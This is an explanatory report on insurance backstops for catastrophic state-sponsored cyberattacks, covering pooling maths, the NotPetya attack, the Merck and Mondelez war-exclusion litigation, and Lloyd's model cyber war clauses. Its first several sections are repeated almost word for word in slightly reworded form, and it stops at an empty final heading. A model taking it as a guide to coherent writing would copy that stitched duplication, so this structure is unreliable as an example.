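# Government backstops for catastrophic losses from state-sponsored cyberattacks

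## What is a government backstop, and why might cyberattacks by states need one?

A government backstop is a commitment by the state to pay part of insured losses above a set level, when an event costs more than private insurers can bear. The insurers still sell the policies and pay ordinary claims. The United States has a backstop for terrorism, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP), which Congress set up in 2002 after insurers had largely stopped covering it. An older backstop, under the Price-Anderson Act, covers nuclear accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear disaster, the nuclear power industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

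In September 2022 the US Treasury asked the public, through a notice in the Federal Register (2022), whether catastrophic cyber incidents call for a federal insurance response too. Much of the worry concerns governments as attackers. A cyberattack is state-sponsored when a government's own agencies carry it out, or when a group does so with a government's backing or approval. Attribution is the finding of who carried out an attack, and on whose behalf. The standard example is NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 and that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the estimate in GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the audit agency of the US Congress.)

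Do losses from state-sponsored attacks need a backstop at all, and is the theft of AI model weights a loss of that kind? Model weights are the learned numbers that give an AI model its abilities. They are stored in files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals.

### How insurance spreads a loss

The price of an insurance policy is called the premium. The deductible is the first part of any loss, which the customer bears, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a firm's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. If an attack costs the firm $300,000, the insurer pays $250,000. If it costs $3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm bears the other $2 million.

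Insurers can make such promises because they make many of them. Suppose 1,000 firms buy policies with no deductible, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that costs $1 million. On average, ten firms claim each year, for a total of $10 million. If the attacks are independent, the total is usually close to that, and more than 20 firms claim in fewer than two years out of a thousand. An insurer with $20 million can therefore almost always pay every claim. Premiums of $10,000 per firm supply half of that money, and investors supply the rest. If the investors want 5 percent a year for putting $10 million at risk, that adds $500 to each policy, so the cover costs about $10,500 plus the insurer's expenses.

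Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms run the same software, and that the 1 percent is the chance of somebody breaking it everywhere at once. Each firm's own risk is unchanged, and claims still average $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the remaining year claims total $1 billion. Investors now have to commit $990 million. Five percent of that is $49.5 million a year, so the premium comes to about $59,500 per firm, for cover that pays out an average of $10,000 a year. Few firms are likely to buy it.

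Real portfolios fall somewhere between these two cases, and it doesn't take much correlation to cause trouble. Write σ for the standard deviation of one firm's loss (a measure of how widely it varies), ρ for the correlation between any two firms' losses, and n for the number of firms. The standard deviation of the average loss per firm is then

σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

Selling more policies shrinks the (1 − ρ)/n term but not the ρ term. With ρ at just 0.05, the standard deviation of total yearly claims in the example rises from about $3 million to about $22 million. This affects how much capital an insurer must hold, because capital requirements depend on the extreme tail of the losses (*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, 2022).

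Accumulation risk is the danger that one event will cause claims under a great many policies at once. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models this risk for firms that rent computing from a few large cloud providers. Pooling works in the model's standard regime, where outages hit customers separately, but in its stressed regime a provider fails and all its users suffer losses at once. The paper's remedy is to balance the portfolio across providers, much as a property insurer avoids insuring too many houses on one flood plain. That should help with accidents, but I expect it to help less against an attacker who can look for whatever the providers have in common.

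## What is a government backstop, and why might cyberattacks by states need one?

A government backstop is a commitment by the state to pay part of insured losses above a set level. Private insurers sell the policies and pay ordinary claims, and the state contributes only when an event costs more than they can bear. The United States has a backstop for terrorism, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP), which Congress set up in 2002 after insurers had largely stopped covering terrorism. An older backstop, under the Price-Anderson Act, covers nuclear accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear disaster, the nuclear power industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

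In September 2022 the US Treasury asked the public, through a notice in the Federal Register (2022), whether catastrophic cyber incidents call for a federal insurance response too. Much of the worry concerns governments as attackers. A cyberattack is state-sponsored when a government's own agencies carry it out, or when a group does so with a government's backing or approval. Attribution is the finding of who carried out an attack, and on whose behalf. The standard example is NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 and that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the estimate in GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the audit agency of the US Congress.)

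The next questions are whether losses from state-sponsored attacks need a backstop at all, and whether the theft of AI model weights is a loss of that kind. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine what an AI model can do. They are stored in files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

### How insurance spreads a loss

The price of an insurance policy is called the premium. The deductible is the amount of any loss that the customer must cover before the insurer pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a firm has a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, and an attack costs it $300,000, the insurer pays $250,000. If the attack costs $3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm covers the other $2 million.

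Insurers can make such promises because they cover many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that costs $1 million, and their policies have no deductible. On average, ten firms claim a total of $10 million a year. If the attacks are independent, the total is rarely far from that, and more than 20 firms claim in fewer than two years out of a thousand. An insurer with $20 million available can therefore almost always pay every claim. Premiums of $10,000 per firm provide half of that money, and investors provide the rest. If the investors want a return of 5 percent a year for putting $10 million at risk, that adds $500 to each policy, so the cover costs about $10,500 plus the insurer's expenses.

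Now suppose that all 1,000 firms run the same software, and that the 1 percent is the chance that someone breaks it everywhere at once. Each firm's own risk is unchanged, and claims still average $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no firm claims, and in the remaining year claims total $1 billion. Investors now have to commit $990 million. Five percent of that is $49.5 million a year, so each firm's annual premium comes to about $59,500, for cover that pays out an average of $10,000 a year. Few firms seem likely to buy it.

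Real portfolios fall somewhere between these two cases, and it doesn't take much correlation to cause trouble. Write σ for the standard deviation of one firm's loss (a measure of how widely it varies), ρ for the correlation between any two firms' losses, and n for the number of firms. The standard deviation of the average loss per firm is then

σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

Selling more policies shrinks the term divided by n but doesn't change the standalone ρ. With ρ at only 0.05, the standard deviation of total yearly claims in the example rises from about $3 million to about $22 million. The insurer must then hold more capital, because capital requirements depend on the extreme tail of the losses (*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, 2022).

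Accumulation risk is the danger that one event causes claims under many insurance policies at once. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model it for firms that rent computing from a few large cloud providers. In their standard regime, outages hit customers separately and pooling works, but in their stressed regime a provider fails and all its customers are affected at once. They propose balancing the portfolio across providers, much as a property insurer avoids insuring too many houses on one flood plain. This should help with accidents, but probably less with an attacker who can look for whatever the providers have in common.

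Insurers also buy reinsurance, which is insurance that covers part of their own losses. Reinsurers pool risks across countries and types of disaster, and cyber insurers rely on them heavily. GAO cites a 2021 figure of 35 to 45 percent of cyber premiums passed on to reinsurers. Pooling works less well for cyber risk because malware may cause losses in Florida and California at once, while a Florida hurricane doesn't affect California. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that federal reinsurance would lower the cost of capital and so let insurers write more policies. In the example above, the $49.5 million would shrink because a government can borrow after a disaster and doesn't need to hold $990 million in advance.

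### When is a risk insurable?

Economists and actuaries have a fairly settled checklist for this, which goes back to criteria that Berliner published in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense it to six conditions:

- The loss happens by chance.
- Insurers can estimate its probability and its size.
- Losses are independent of one another.
- The largest possible loss has a bound.
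- There is a premium that both buyer and insurer can accept.
- Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear the loss, stays limited.

A deliberate attack mostly meets the first of these conditions. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the condition as a loss outside the deliberate control of the insured. Burglary is insurable on the same basis, even though burglars act on purpose.

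The probability of a state cyberattack is hard to estimate. Pain (2023), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, notes that the harm from a man-made peril depends on the motives and resources of attackers and victims, which standard statistical methods typically cannot model. How often states attack depends partly on their foreign policy, and the last decade's insurance claims are a poor guide to that policy. The cost of an attack is just as hard to estimate. A 2020 review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that estimated costs in scenarios of severe incidents ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion per event.

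State-sponsored cyberattacks most weaken the condition that insured losses be independent of one another. A state can spend months finding a flaw in software that everybody uses, and in a war it has reason to launch several attacks in the same week. Leung and colleagues examine a parallel case that needs no attacker, the failure of one large AI provider on which thousands of insured firms rely. They judge that this risk meets the conditions for insurability on chance and moral hazard, but not on independence or a bounded maximum loss. It also fails on price, because a premium that covered the worst case would exceed anything customers would pay. An attack on a widely used software supplier has much the same structure, since many insured firms depend on a single company.

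GAO describes systemic cyberattacks as having no clear maximum loss, but policy limits cap what insurers owe under each cyber policy. Victims bear the rest. The difference between the economic loss and the part that insurance pays is called the protection gap, and an insurer can always reduce its own risk by widening that gap.

Huang and colleagues include a condition that the six-part list lacks: the parties must be able to verify what happened. They note that a cyber incident may be obvious while its cause remains uncertain. This causes difficulty when a policy's cover depends on attribution, as it does under a war exclusion for hostile acts of states.

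Private insurers may still be able to cope with such losses. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and expect a $200 billion cyber event about once in 206 years, which they think the global insurance market could bear. This extrapolation goes far beyond the five years of data, and the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is 621 years. Hardly anyone disputes that correlated losses are harder to insure, but people disagree about how large those losses can get.

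### Three kinds of cyber loss

Most cyber losses are routine. A criminal group locks one company's files and demands a ransom, or steals its customer records, and the loss is largely unrelated to losses at other companies. Insurers handle these losses reasonably well. Their policies generally cover ransom payments, lost income and the cost of cleaning up after a breach, and The Geneva Association (2026) reports a global study in which 92 percent of notified losses fell within the cover. Henderson and colleagues regard even the ransomware wave of 2020 to 2022, which hurt insurers badly, as just a run of unusually frequent and severe single-company losses. Very large losses can also be routine in this sense. The breaches at Marriott and Capital One probably used up $350 million and $400 million of cover, and the market absorbed both.

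Catastrophic losses spread across many firms, but there is no agreed threshold for them. One industry index starts at $250 million of insured losses worldwide and another at $500 million in the United States, while Henderson and colleagues set the threshold at $1 billion of economic loss. The Treasury's notice in the Federal Register lists three broader factors to weigh: the size of the loss, how many entities share it, and how far it affects critical services. NotPetya counts as catastrophic, and so does the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a security company's faulty update knocked out its customers' computers with no attacker involved.

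Espionage is different again because it copies data without destroying it. The victim's systems keep running and its files remain, but it no longer has sole possession of the information. The damage depends on what the thief does with it, and may come years later or fall on somebody else. The breach costs that GAO lists as typical of cyber policies include notifying customers, restoring data and hiring forensic investigators. These are costs of responding to a theft, and are a poor measure of what the stolen information is worth.

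A government can be behind any of the three. North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 struck a single company, NotPetya struck firms across the world, and states spy all the time. "State-sponsored" and "catastrophic" are therefore separate properties of an attack. The case for a backstop rests on the accumulation of losses and is strongest for attacks that have both properties. The theft of model weights looks at first like espionage against one firm, but it might look quite different if someone later used the stolen model to carry out harmful attacks.

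### What a government can do

A backstop is the option in which the government shares losses. Insurers keep selling policies and paying claims up to an agreed point, and the government promises in advance to pay above that point. The government can charge for this promise, though the terrorism programme charges nothing in advance and recovers at least some of its payments later through surcharges on commercial policies. Leung and colleagues compare six ways of dealing with correlated AI losses, including industry pools and bonds that pass catastrophe risk to investors. They find that a government backstop has the greatest capacity for extreme losses but also the greatest moral hazard.

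The government can instead insure directly, collecting the premiums and owing the claims itself. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions, must fund itself from premiums and other nonfederal money. Federal crop insurance also collects premiums, but the law subsidizes them and they do not cover the program's costs.

A government can also promise nothing and then lend or pay once the damage is done. The federal Disaster Relief Fund works like this. It collects no premiums, and nobody knows beforehand who will receive the money. In the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress had no programme in place for lost business revenue, and went on to spend trillions of dollars on response and recovery. GAO calls the expectation of such aid an implicit exposure, and warns that a catastrophic cyberattack could create an enormous one. In a Treasury speech of November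 2023, *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele*, Steele called waiting until after the event "sub-optimal for everyone". *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* (2024), from BENS, an association of business executives, makes the stronger claim that a rescue afterwards would cost far more than a backstop. That seems plausible if the government charges for the backstop or recovers its payments, but less obvious if it does neither. Moral hazard can also arise without a promise. People who expect disaster aid sometimes skip flood insurance, and firms that expect a rescue could likewise neglect cybersecurity.

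Finally, the government can fund prevention, such as better defences, warnings from intelligence agencies and research into more secure systems. Prevention makes a loss less likely or smaller, while the other three options determine who pays for it. Insurers can also encourage good security by charging lower premiums for it, but Huang and colleagues are right that compensation does not in itself reduce the underlying risk. Money can replace the computers and cover the lost sales after a destructive attack, but compensating the owner of stolen model weights does not remove the thief's copy.

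## What did NotPetya and the Merck case settle about war exclusions?

Policy limits cap what an insurer owes after a state-sponsored attack, but a war exclusion, which removes cover for losses from war or hostile acts by states, can reduce that amount to zero. Property insurers have used these clauses for generations, though apparently no insurer had invoked one over a cyberattack before NotPetya. The drug maker Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that Russia had launched the malware as part of its hostilities against Ukraine. Merck won in two New Jersey courts, and the parties settled before the state's highest court could rule.

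### How the attack spread

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program sold by a Ukrainian firm called Intellect Service. About 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it to pay their taxes, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then added backdoors (hidden ways in) to the program's updates.

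A Merck server in Ukraine automatically checked for software updates and downloaded the corrupted ones. Merck's investigation, quoted in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), found that the attackers had broken into the software firm before 14 April 2017. From then until late June, they could send commands to customers' machines and collect information from them, disguising the traffic as routine update checks.

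They released NotPetya on 27 June. It combined two hacking tools, EternalBlue and Mimikatz. EternalBlue ran code on Windows computers that lacked a recent patch. The US National Security Agency had developed it, and hackers had leaked it that April. Mimikatz pulled passwords out of a computer's memory. A company that had patched most of its machines was still exposed, because NotPetya could infect one unpatched computer, take the passwords stored there and use them to enter the patched ones.

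NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and over 40,000 in the end. It encrypted data on each machine and displayed a ransom demand. Some victims paid within hours but could not recover their files, because the attackers had kept no keys that could decrypt them. Merck's production facilities went offline, and the company could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines.

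NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where its victims included the oil company Rosneft. The usual figure of $10 billion for the worldwide damage comes from a White House assessment, and the losses that companies reported are much smaller. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified eight listed companies hit directly. Their reported costs come to about $1.8 billion, including $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The study conservatively estimates that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because the companies could not deliver.

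Crosignani and colleagues estimate Merck's losses alone at $670 million for 2017, Steinberg and colleagues put them at $870 million, and Merck's insurance claim was for more than $1.4 billion. Dyson (2022), reporting for S&P Global, cites an industry estimate that NotPetya could cost insurers more than $3 billion. If that and the White House figure are roughly right, insurance paid for about a third of the damage at most, leaving a protection gap of around $7 billion.

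### Who blamed Russia, and when

Official attribution took nearly eight months. In January 2018 *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA held the Russian military responsible. The British government publicly did the same on 15 February. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* cited the assessment of Britain's cyber security agency that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The White House followed within hours, according to Axios's *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined them, and Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland declared their support. The Russian embassy in London said the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

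In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names four of them as developers of parts of NotPetya. An indictment is only an accusation, but few cyberattacks have a better-documented attribution.

Merck gave notice of its loss in July 2017, and the insurers replied with a letter reserving their rights. They expressly raised the war exclusion in March 2018, a few weeks after the British and American statements. In August 2018 most of them denied the claim, citing a consultant's conclusion that people working for or on behalf of Russia had "very likely" orchestrated the attack.

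Merck argued that NotPetya was ransomware and not an official act of the Russian state. Neither court decided whether this was true. Both found that the exclusion would not apply even if Russia was responsible, so the case provides very little guidance on how an insurer could prove that a state was behind an attack.

### Merck's policies and the two sides' arguments

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of loss that they do not specifically exclude. They provided $1.75 billion of cover in three layers, above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly treated the corruption of data or software as physical damage, so they covered the damage from NotPetya unless an exclusion applied.

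Accounts differ on how many insurers Merck sued. Liberatore (2023), in *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*, counts 15 insurers and eight reinsurers, while Dyson counts 33 in all, including 13 syndicates at Lloyd's of London. The title page of the appeal opinion lists a little over 30, which supports the higher count. Most had settled by the time of the appeal, and the remaining eight were contesting about $699 million, just under 40 percent of Merck's cover.

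All eight insurers relied on essentially the same clause, which excluded loss or damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces, or an agent of either.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya, and relied mainly on "hostile". The word's broad dictionary meaning is showing ill will or a desire to harm, and a government that releases destructive malware on its neighbour surely shows both. James Rocap, a lawyer for the insurer AIG, told the appeal judges that Russia had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine during a conflict between the two countries, and that Merck's losses were "collateral damage". Laura Foggan, for an insurers' trade association, added that nobody can expect a general exclusion to list every kind of act it covers.

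Merck replied that an ordinary reader would take the clause to be about armed force, and that the insurers had left the wording unchanged even though they knew cyberattacks had become common. A group of insurance law scholars supported Merck, pointing out that insurers could have used readily available clauses that exclude or limit cover for cyber losses. Several professors of international law, also supporting Merck, argued that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant armed force between states, and that the US government had taken care not to widen those terms to include malicious cyber activity.

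At the hearing in February 2023, Judge Heidi Currier asked how NotPetya could be a warlike action when so much of the damage was in the United States, where Merck had suffered over 80 percent of its losses. The location of the damage does not by itself defeat the insurers' argument, because a stray missile is still an act of war if it lands in a neutral country. Location did not decide the case.

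### Why Merck won

Trial court judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. He reasoned that the insurers had kept the exclusion's wording the same for many years despite the growth of cyberattacks, so Merck "had every right to anticipate" that it applied only to traditional warfare. Many accounts date the ruling to January 2022 because the court filings became public on 13 January.

The Appellate Division upheld his decision on 1 May 2023, in an opinion by Judge Currier. The opinion starts from New Jersey's rules for reading insurance policies. Once a customer shows that a loss falls within the basic cover, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and where the wording fairly supports two meanings they adopt the one that favours cover, but they enforce clear exclusions. One example the judges cited was a case in which the policy excluded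 damage from lifting more than a machine's rated capacity and the customer had admitted overloading its crane.

Under these rules, a court must read exclusions narrowly, so it can hardly give "hostile" the widest dictionary meaning, as the insurers wanted. The judges held that the clause "requires the involvement of military action" and that a government's ill will is not enough. NotPetya did not qualify because it struck a civilian software company and, through it, that company's civilian customers.

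The judges then looked at the clause's history. Lloyd's insurers began excluding war from marine policies in the eighteenth century, and the phrase "hostile or warlike action", or a close variant, dates from the 1950s. The judges found no earlier ruling on these exact words or on a cyberattack, so they turned to cases about similar clauses.

| Case | What happened | Did the court treat it as war? |
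|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt v. Travelers' (1920) | A German submarine sank the *Lusitania*, and an insured passenger died | Yes. A navy acted on its government's instructions during a war |
| Queen Insurance v. Globe & Rutgers (1922) | Two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy | No. Faulty navigation caused the collision |
| Stanbery v. Aetna Life (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Yes, although Congress had not declared war |
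| International Dairy v. American Home (1970) | A flare from an unidentified aircraft burned a milk plant near Saigon | Yes. The flare was part of a military operation |
| Pan American v. Aetna (1974) | Hijackers seized an airliner, which an explosion then destroyed | No. War means hostilities between governments |
| Holiday Inns v. Aetna (1983) | Fighting between factions damaged a hotel in Beirut | No. The factions were not states |
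| Diamond Shamrock v. Aetna (1992) | A maker of Agent Orange paid to settle claims by Vietnam veterans | Yes. The herbicide's only foreseeable use was in war |
| Universal Cable v. Atlantic Specialty (2019) | Hamas fired rockets into Israel, and a company relocated its operations | No. Hamas was not acting as a sovereign power |

The judges concluded from these cases that such clauses cover actions "clearly connected to war or, at least, to a military action or objective". They found the convoy case especially similar to Merck's. The two ships were sailing together because of the war, but the war did not cause their collision, and the judges considered NotPetya's connection to military action similarly weak.

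The comparison is not very convincing. The convoy collision was an accident, whereas somebody built NotPetya to destroy data. In the other three cases that went against the insurers, the people who did the damage were not acting for a recognised state. None of the eight cases concerns a government that deliberately wrecked property by unconventional means. The court in the Saigon case also remarked that a hostile act need not involve a weapon and could consist of extinguishing a navigation light for a hostile purpose, which helps the insurers. Disabling a port's computers is arguably the modern equivalent. The insurers also pointed out that the Agent Orange exclusion had not mentioned herbicides. The judges answered that the herbicide harmed soldiers in an actual war. That was a reasonable answer, since armed forces were fighting a war in every case where an insurer succeeded.

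### Did the judges ignore the words about peacetime?

The exclusion covers hostile action by governments "in time of peace or war", and critics think the courts gave those words too little effect. The law firm Kennedys makes this objection in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, which concerns Walsh's ruling and predates the appeal. It complains that Walsh added the word "traditional" to the clause and relied mostly on cases from before the internet. Walsh quoted a dictionary definition of "hostile" as pertaining to an enemy but never explained why NotPetya fell outside it. Kennedys also observes that the clause doesn't list bombs or rockets, yet nobody would take that omission to mean that the policy covers them.

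The appeal judges answered part of this. They addressed "hostile" directly and asked whether the action was military, which is a better test than whether it was traditional. Their reading still gives the reference to peacetime a function, because a state can shell a border town or blockade a port without being at war. The insurers' definition would exclude far too much. If it excluded any government action that shows ill will, a customer would lose its cover if a vindictive foreign official had its warehouse set on fire. Buyers of all-risks policies are unlikely to have understood the clause that way.

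The insurers might have won, however, if they had read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering destructive action by a state's armed forces against an enemy in a continuing conflict. The clause names military forces separately from governments, and the GRU is a military agency. Russian and Ukrainian forces were still fighting in 2017, as Steinberg and colleagues note, and the White House had linked NotPetya to Russia's involvement in that conflict.

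The judges nevertheless described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". This seems the weakest step in the opinion, because it is largely a factual judgement and they made it on summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a case without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wanted a trial, which on this issue was the insurers. The insurers are partly to blame, since they had conceded the word "warlike" and asked for a definition of "hostile" that no court was likely to accept.

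### Two settlements and a narrow precedent

The New Jersey Supreme Court might have cleared this up. It agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal, and one brief it received stressed that the laws of war apply to cyber operations during armed conflict. But in the first week of January 2024, days before the argument, the parties told the court they had settled. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) describes the terms as confidential, so outsiders do not know how much of the disputed $699 million Merck received. The court's order in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024) dismissed the appeals with prejudice, so the insurers cannot bring them again.

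A similar dispute in Illinois had already ended the same way. NotPetya hit about 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops at the snack maker Mondelez, which claimed more than $100 million under a property policy from Zurich American. Zurich was also one of the eight insurers still contesting Merck's claim when that case ended. Mondelez's policy expressly covered damage from the "malicious introduction of machine code", and its war exclusion was nearly identical to Merck's. Zurich took eleven months to deny the claim, according to Garrie and Rosen (2019), and Mondelez sued in October 2018.

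Mondelez's NotPetya suit against Zurich reached a jury, but the companies announced a settlement on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). The jury therefore gave no verdict, and the settlement cannot be cited as precedent. An insurance specialist at the broker Aon told The Record that he was not much surprised by the settlement, because Zurich had been "in a bit of hot water" (*Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*).

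That leaves the Appellate Division's opinion as the main authority from the two disputes. The court approved it for publication, so trial judges in New Jersey must follow it. Judges in other states may find it persuasive but need not follow it, and the New Jersey Supreme Court could still disagree. The opinion also covers only one old wording of the exclusion in property policies, and the judges expressly declined to say which cyberattacks that wording might exclude. Malware that shut down a power grid as troops crossed the border would have a much clearer military objective than NotPetya, and an insurer with the old clause could still refuse to pay for the damage.

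The practical lesson for insurers was to change the wording of their exclusions. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, in *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), concluded that proof of Russian responsibility would not have been enough to defeat the claim, and that insurers who want to exclude state-backed operations with no link to military action must say so specifically in their policies. Many insurers have rewritten their clauses, and the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, had published model exclusions for cyber policies in November 2021, a few weeks before Walsh ruled. One of the law professors who had supported Merck suggests in Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation* that, because of these changes, the exact question in the two cases may not come up again, though the new clauses have ambiguities of their own. Merck's victory therefore gives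 little protection to a company whose insurer has rewritten the exclusion, and that company could have to bear the cost of the next NotPetya itself.

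## Which state-backed cyberattacks do insurers now exclude?

The strictest new clauses exclude any hostile use of a computer by a state. The more common ones exclude a state's attack only if it is part of a war or seriously damages a country's essential services or security. How much a company would lose from another attack like NotPetya would therefore depend on which exclusion its insurer uses.

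### Cover that nobody meant to sell

*Cyber and technology exposure*, by the insurance broker Lockton, describes how hackers made machinery at Iranian steel mills malfunction in June 2022, starting a severe fire. If a mill like that had an ordinary fire policy written without hackers in mind, the insurer would probably have to pay, because nothing in the policy would exclude a fire caused by hacking. The insurer would never have charged for that risk. The industry calls this silent cyber, meaning cover for cyber losses that exists only because the policy doesn't exclude them.

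In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, told them to plan how to reduce this unintended exposure. Lloyd's of London then required every policy to state whether it covers cyber losses, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*. Lloyd's is a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance under rules that Lloyd's sets. But the rush to comply led to inconsistent wordings, and insurers outside Lloyd's can still sell policies that don't mention cyber losses, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

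Most kinds of insurance had long excluded war, but cyber liability policies frequently had no broad war exclusion, according to Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022). A cyber insurer could therefore have owed money to a large share of its customers after a single attack by a state.

### What Lloyd's required

On 16 August 2022 Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5381, which required all standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks from 31 March 2023. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) summarises the rule as applying to "any state backed cyber-attack" unless Lloyd's agrees otherwise, but the minimum requirements are narrower than that. A policy must:

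- exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless it already has a separate war exclusion
- exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities
- make clear whether it also excludes losses on computers outside the affected state
- set out a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state
- define its key terms clearly.

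A syndicate can therefore still cover a foreign government's hack of one company in peacetime. Rachel Turk, the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's, explained the reasoning in a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). She accepted that some systemic cyber risk does not involve states, and that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk. But she argued that a state may attack to disrupt another state, and so may design its attacks to cause widespread failures.

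### The four model clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association drafted four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. They are titled *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) through *No. 4*, but insurers know them by the codes LMA5564 to LMA5567.

The revised clauses use the same definitions. A cyber operation is the use of a computer by a state, or by someone it directs or controls, to disrupt a computer system or to copy, remove, alter or destroy information in one. War means armed conflict involving physical force, between states or within one, so a cyberattack alone is not war. An impacted state is one that has suffered a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning because an essential service was disrupted.

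| Clause | Cyber operation that is part of a war | Other operation that creates an impacted state | Any other cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA5564 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA5565 | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded, but subject to separate limits |
| LMA5566 | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| LMA5567 | Excluded | Excluded, except for effects on computers outside the impacted state | Not excluded |

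LMA5565 leaves its separate limits blank for the insurer to fill in. A policy with a $10 million limit might pay at most $2 million for any one state operation. If the insurer leaves the limits blank, the policy pays nothing for cyber operations, which in effect makes it the same as LMA5564.

LMA5567's exception for computers outside the impacted state does not apply to cyber operations that are part of a war. If a wartime attack in Europe spreads to a factory in Ohio, the factory's losses are excluded even though the United States is not in the war. A clause from the broker Marsh restored cover for computers outside the warring states, but Lloyd's has barred its syndicates from using such clauses since 1 January 2025. Syndicates that want to cover wartime cyberattacks must do so expressly, for example through a separate product.

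Araullo (2026), in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*, calls LMA5567 the most widely adopted wording. The association's list of *Cyber War Clauses* points the same way: about 20 of the roughly 30 wordings that it classifies have the same basic structure, including versions from AIG, Beazley and Zurich. (The list does not show how many policies use each one.)

The phrase "major detrimental impact" is the vaguest part of these clauses. The model clauses name financial institutions, health services and utilities as examples of essential services, and Lockton notes that it is open to interpretation whether transport and telecommunications also count. Beazley's *War and Cyber War Exclusion* (2023) adds emergency services, food, energy and transport, so it probably excludes more attacks. None of the clauses specifies how many people must be affected or for how long.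 Simmons & Simmons consider preventing a country from functioning to be a high threshold, and ask whether the exclusion would still apply if the state restored its security quickly.

The 2023 revision narrowed the clauses in some ways. The Lloyd's Market Association dropped an exclusion in two of the originals, LMA5565 and LMA5566, for all retaliatory cyber operations among seven named powers, including the United States, Russia and China, however small the damage. It also dropped a reference to local authorities. The originals had counted property damage ordered by any "public or local authority" as war, and Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) warned that this could include acts by Hamas, which would reverse the outcome of the Universal Cable case.

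In other ways the revision made the clauses broader. It added operations in "immediate preparation for a war" and added copying information to the definition of a cyber operation. Under the 2021 definition a state had to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information, so a spy who only copied files fell outside all four clauses.

### Who decides that a state was responsible?

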